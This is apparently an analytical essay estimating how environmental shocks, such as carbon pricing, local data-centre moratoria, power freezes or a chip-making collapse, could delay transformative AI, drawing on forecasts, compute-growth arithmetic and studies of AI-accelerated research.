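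Clean energy has limited these increases. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024, yet the company reported that emissions from their energy use fell by 12%. Microsoft's emissions rose by 23% while its energy use grew by 168%. In these figures, the companies get credit for clean power they buy under contract, even if a data centre sometimes runs on gas. The companies have paid for a lot of wind and solar power because of their pledges, but the pledges are voluntary, and the companies have fallen behind on them while continuing to build data centres.

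### What a carbon price would add to an hour of computing

A binding carbon price would be harder to ignore, but AI companies could easily afford it. An H100 and its supporting equipment use 1.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an hour. At $100 a tonne, each kilogram of carbon dioxide costs 10 cents. With power from an onsite gas plant, the sum is

1.7 kWh × 0.48 kg per kWh × $0.10 per kg = $0.08

Renting the chip costs about $2 an hour, so the carbon price would add 4% to that cost. The table compares other power plants. It counts only the carbon dioxide they emit, not methane leaks from wells and pipelines.

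| Source of electricity | Carbon dioxide per kWh | Added cost per hour | Share of $2 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas plant | 0.35 kg | 6 cents | 3% |
| Onsite gas generators | 0.48 kg | 8 cents | 4% |
| Coal plant | 0.95 kg | 16 cents | 8% |

AI companies have already absorbed a 30% rise in chip rental prices, so another 4% would hardly slow them. On fixed budgets, they could buy about 4% less computing power, which better chips would make up for in about five weeks.

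Even a carbon price of $300 a tonne would add only 12% to the cost of computing powered by onsite gas. It would affect companies' choice of electricity source more than the amount of computing they bought, because solar power and batteries would become a better deal than gas.

### Would blocked projects move elsewhere?

A town's refusal slows AI less if the developer can build elsewhere. So far, construction has kept growing despite the opposition. The property company CBRE found a record amount of data center capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia as the site of more building (Vincent, 2026). But this doesn't prove that opponents drove projects from one place to another. In late 2025, planned capacity grew fastest in percentage terms in New Mexico, Indiana and Wyoming, which Wood Mackenzie attributes mainly to their supplies of natural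 gas.

A small number of counties willing to host data centres could keep the AI industry growing. About 20 campuses of 1 GW would provide nearly all the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2026. The country has more than 3,000 counties, although many lack the power, land or fibre connections for a campus.

The risk is that the places suited to data centres turn against them at about the same time. In Georgia, where Atlanta is having a data centre boom, at least 24 local governments had imposed pauses by April, and the next governor wants a statewide one. Some communities now act as soon as a neighbour attracts a project. Superior, Wisconsin, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Opposition campaigns have also appeared in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Governments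 in China and the Gulf face less pressure from voters, but American companies may be unwilling or legally unable to move their most advanced chips there.

Nuclear power is the most worrying precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost 30 years. The newsletter Faster, Please! argues that data centres are different because nuclear power suffered as much from poor economics as from lost public support, whereas investors still expect AI to pay. It predicts that data centres will cost more and take longer to build, but that construction will continue. That seems right as long as investors keep funding it. If they lost confidence, local opposition would make it easier for them to abandon projects.

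If opponents permanently blocked half of all new AI capacity worldwide, far more than they have managed so far, the industry's power capacity would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. With chips also becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, computing power would still almost double annually. Growth that takes five years on the current trend would take nearly seven. Even if every country banned new data centres, companies could increase computing power by about 40% a year, without using more electricity, by replacing the chips in existing ones.

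## Would an environmental shock come before transformative AI, and how long would it delay it?

If transformative AI is three years away, there is little time for an environmental shock to occur and little remaining progress for it to slow. Over 30 years, a serious shock is much more likely, and slower growth in computing power would cause a longer delay.

### When forecasters expect transformative AI

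Most forecasters give dates for AGI, for AI that can take over AI research, or for full automation, and few forecast "transformative AI" by name.

The shortest forecasts are very recent. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027. They work at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to the website Digg. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier this year that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more, but he now expects it by 2030, as he writes in *The avalanche that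 hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who also worked on Ho and colleagues' study of chip efficiency, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026, in Korean) reports that the LEAP panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median of 2050 for AGI in a survey that ended in May.

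| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the world's best human team without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Legg | AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
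| Metaculus users | AI that passes a two-hour interrogation by a judge and can assemble a model car | Median 2033 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP panel | AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median 2050 |

The Metaculus figure predates this autumn's rush of forecasts. Its middle 50% interval ran from 2028 to 2045, so even a group with a median of 2033 saw a one-in-four chance of waiting almost two decades or more.

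None of these events is quite the same as transformative AI. AI could outperform every expert for some years before it transformed the economy, and full automation would probably come after that transformation.

Recent experience favours the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median date that more than 1,000 AI researchers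 gave for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI did so in September 2026.

However, most of the same forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, so it will probably arrive later than the shortest forecasts for AI research. Around seven years is a reasonable middle estimate, but nobody can rule out several decades.

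### How the risk grows with the wait

Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* of an environmental shock serious enough to hold back AI's computing power for several years. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

| Wait for transformative AI | Arrives in about | Chance of a shock first, at 0.5% a year | At 2% a year |
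|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2033 | 3% | 13% |
| 14 years | 2040 | 7% | 25% |
| 24 years | 2050 | 11% | 38% |
| 35 years | 2061 | 16% | 51% |

At the same yearly risk, an environmental shock is four to five times as likely to come before transformative AI if AI is 35 years away as it is if AI is 7 years away. People who agree about the climate can therefore disagree about the danger to AI because they expect transformative AI at different times.

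The two yearly rates, 0.5% (one such shock every 200 years) and 2% (one every 50), are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true figure. The past century gives some support to the lower rate. Wars and the Great Depression disrupted world industry in that time, but no drought, storm or depleted resource held it back for years. The chance of a century without such a shock would be 61% at the lower rate and only 13% at the higher one.

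As the planet warms, the past becomes a weaker guide to the future, and the yearly risk may rise. If it rose steadily from 0.5% to 2% over 35 years, the total risk would be 36%, but the risk over the first seven years would be only about 4%. The known tipping points add much more to the later risk than to the earlier risk, since even if the Atlantic circulation began to collapse in the late 2030s, the main effects would take decades to arrive.

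At the 2% rate, someone who gives even odds to a 7-year wait and a 35-year wait for transformative AI should put the chance of a shock at 32%. About four-fifths of that risk comes from the longer wait. So someone who thinks transformative AI is probably close can still reasonably worry about environmental shocks, mostly because they might be wrong about the timing.

These figures are also the chances of a shock, which may not stall AI. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz was a severe shock to gas buyers, but TSMC grew throughout. If one in five of the shocks counted here halted AI progress for a decade, the chances in the 2% column would fall to about 3% over 7 years and 13% over 35.

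### How long slower growth would delay AI

Nobody knows how much more computing power transformative AI needs, or whether computing power would be enough. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats both as open questions. A hundredfold rise is a convenient yardstick. If computing power is multiplied by *g* each year, that takes

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(*g*)

A hundredfold rise in computing power would take 5 years at the current growth rate of 2.5-fold a year and 11 years at 1.5-fold a year. The slower rate would require the power supply to grow by about 7% a year. If the power supply stopped growing and only the chips improved, computing power would grow 1.4-fold a year, and the hundredfold rise would take 14 years. The last part of that rise might also need a new kind of chip, because by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, conventional chips would reach their efficiency limit around 2038.

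Better software would shorten the delay. Software improvements have multiplied what each chip can do by about 2.7 every year, so five years on the current trend would bring a 150-fold gain from software as well as the hundredfold gain in computing power. The last column below shows how long the same combined progress would take if software kept improving at that pace.

| Growth in computing power | Hundredfold rise in computing power | Same combined progress, with software at its usual pace |
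|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (current trend) | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 11 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.4-fold a year (power frozen) | 14 years | 7.2 years |

On these figures, a power freeze would delay AI by only about two years. The delay could be longer, though, because software research also needs compute. Researchers test ideas by training models with them, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that software advances depend on growing compute. If they do, a power freeze would slow software progress as well as compute growth.

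The main study of this problem is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It measures AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months.

Their model has two parts. AI's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the software. Software quality, in turn, improves through experiments, which get less productive as the easy ideas run out. Over time this settles into a simple relationship:

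growth of software quality = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much faster research goes when researchers have more compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth.

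By this reasoning, if power were frozen, the time horizon would double every 19 months instead of every seven. Software progress would slow by the same proportion as growth in computing power, and AI would take 14 years to make the progress it now makes in five.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same software but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, a tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor at every size and in both families. A single factor explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. But the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive.

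In the model, if compute growth slows after about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years, because AI reaches that standard later and more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. An environmental shock would likewise cause the longest delays to the capabilities that were still furthest off.

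If transformative AI were seven years away on the current trend, a lasting power freeze would put it 10 years away if software kept improving at its usual pace or, at the other extreme, 19 years away if software progress slowed as much as growth in computing power. A 14-year wait would become 20 or 38 years. Such a freeze could therefore delay transformative AI by a decade or more without stalling AI, which would still improve every year.

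Few shocks would freeze the power supply for that long. If the freeze lasted five years and growth then returned to its old pace, the delay would be only about 18 months to three years, because AI would still make part of its normal progress during the freeze.

### What happens when the money stops growing

A 2025 forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, reached a similar result without assuming an environmental shock. The computing power of the largest training systems had been growing 3.55-fold a year, largely because developers kept spending more on them. At that pace, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post argued that nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If spending stayed flat, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, as each dollar bought more of it. Training systems were on course to grow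 about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate doing that again would take 22 years, until 2050.

One commenter thought the later slowdown would be milder. If chip factories kept expanding by 30% a year and chips improved by 20% a year, computing power would grow 1.56-fold annually, and the second 2,000-fold rise would take 17 years. Another commenter expected the slowdown to go unnoticed at first, because companies need time to learn how to use the computing power they already have. If growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. This commenter guessed, with low confidence, that even if companies stopped adding compute and hiring altogether, the rate of software progress would take two or three years to halve.

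That lag would soften a short environmental shock. A company that lost its supply of new chips for a year or two could spend the time making better use of its old ones.

The post's dates now look too early. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, so AI revenue is much closer to covering the cost of large systems than the post assumed. The post also raised doubts about whether training models to reason would give them new abilities or only bring out existing ones. AI's results in mathematics this year make the second possibility much harder to believe. But the post's arithmetic will still apply whenever spending levels off, which could happen if an environmental shock sharply reduced investment.

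### Can AI make up for lost computing power?

The calculations so far leave out AI's own contribution to research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, predicted that limits on compute would slow AI progress somewhat and that more investment in software would partly offset this. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once its time horizon reached tens of hours.

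The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team examined internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

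Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If software research sped up by that much and stayed there, software would improve 5.4-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. Even with power frozen, chips and software together would then give a 7.6-fold gain a year. That is more than the 6.75-fold gain on the old trend, so AI's help would fully offset the freeze.

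There are good reasons to doubt that the speed-up would continue in full during a freeze. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimate also falls from 2 to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in compute for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but developers use more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

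AI assistance also uses a lot of computing power. Patel reports that by the end of August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were using more than $7,000 of coding agents a day. In a power shortage, those agents would compete for chips with the experiments they were running.

Some researchers think an intelligence explosion could happen soon without any new chips, because each generation of AI would find ways to use the existing ones more efficiently. Erdil describes a version in which ten years of progress happen in six months, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it above 50% (both in Patel's podcast). If such an explosion is possible, a power freeze that came after it had started would hardly matter. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that compute is the only limit on software research. If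 AI labour can replace a good part of that compute, the delays they estimate are too long.

If recent AI forecasts are even roughly right, hardly any environmental process is fast enough to stall AI before transformative AI arrives. In February, the AI Futures Project expected slower growth in compute and staff to slow AI progress, leaving aside AI's help with research (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Nine months later, after METR's report, all its forecasters thought AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. They put the chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually every mental task by the end of that year at 35–65%. At the extreme end, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November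 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Tadepalli objects that AI that excels at AI research would not automatically lead to AI that excels at everything else. People with long timelines expect other bottlenecks, such as collecting data in fields outside AI research. An environmental shock could make those bottlenecks worse. Software can improve while running on existing chips, but if factories, laboratories and hospitals are short of money or power, AI will learn less from them and take longer to transform them.

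### If chip-making collapsed

A collapse of chip-making would be much worse than a power freeze, because old chips could not be replaced with better ones. The world's computing power would shrink as chips wore out. If a tenth of the chips still working failed each year, just over a third of the original stock would be left after ten years.

AI companies would have some room to adapt. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it ran. If governments or a few companies pooled the existing chips, developers could in principle do a training run about 40 times as large without making any more. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so that would allow a little over two years of further growth. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the chips are split among rival owners and are being used to serve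 customers.

After that, progress would depend on software alone. If software could keep improving 2.7-fold a year on a shrinking stock of chips, AI would still advance quickly. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, software gains fade once experimental compute stops growing. If the model is right, a decade-long collapse of chip-making would cause a full stall.

Recovery would add to the delay. If chip factories closed for five years and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, the world would lose about 41% of its AI computing power. Replacing it would take another seven months even if growth immediately returned to 2.5-fold a year. Recovery would almost certainly take longer than that, since engineers would have found other work and specialised suppliers would have closed. There is no close precedent, because chip-making continued through every shock on record.
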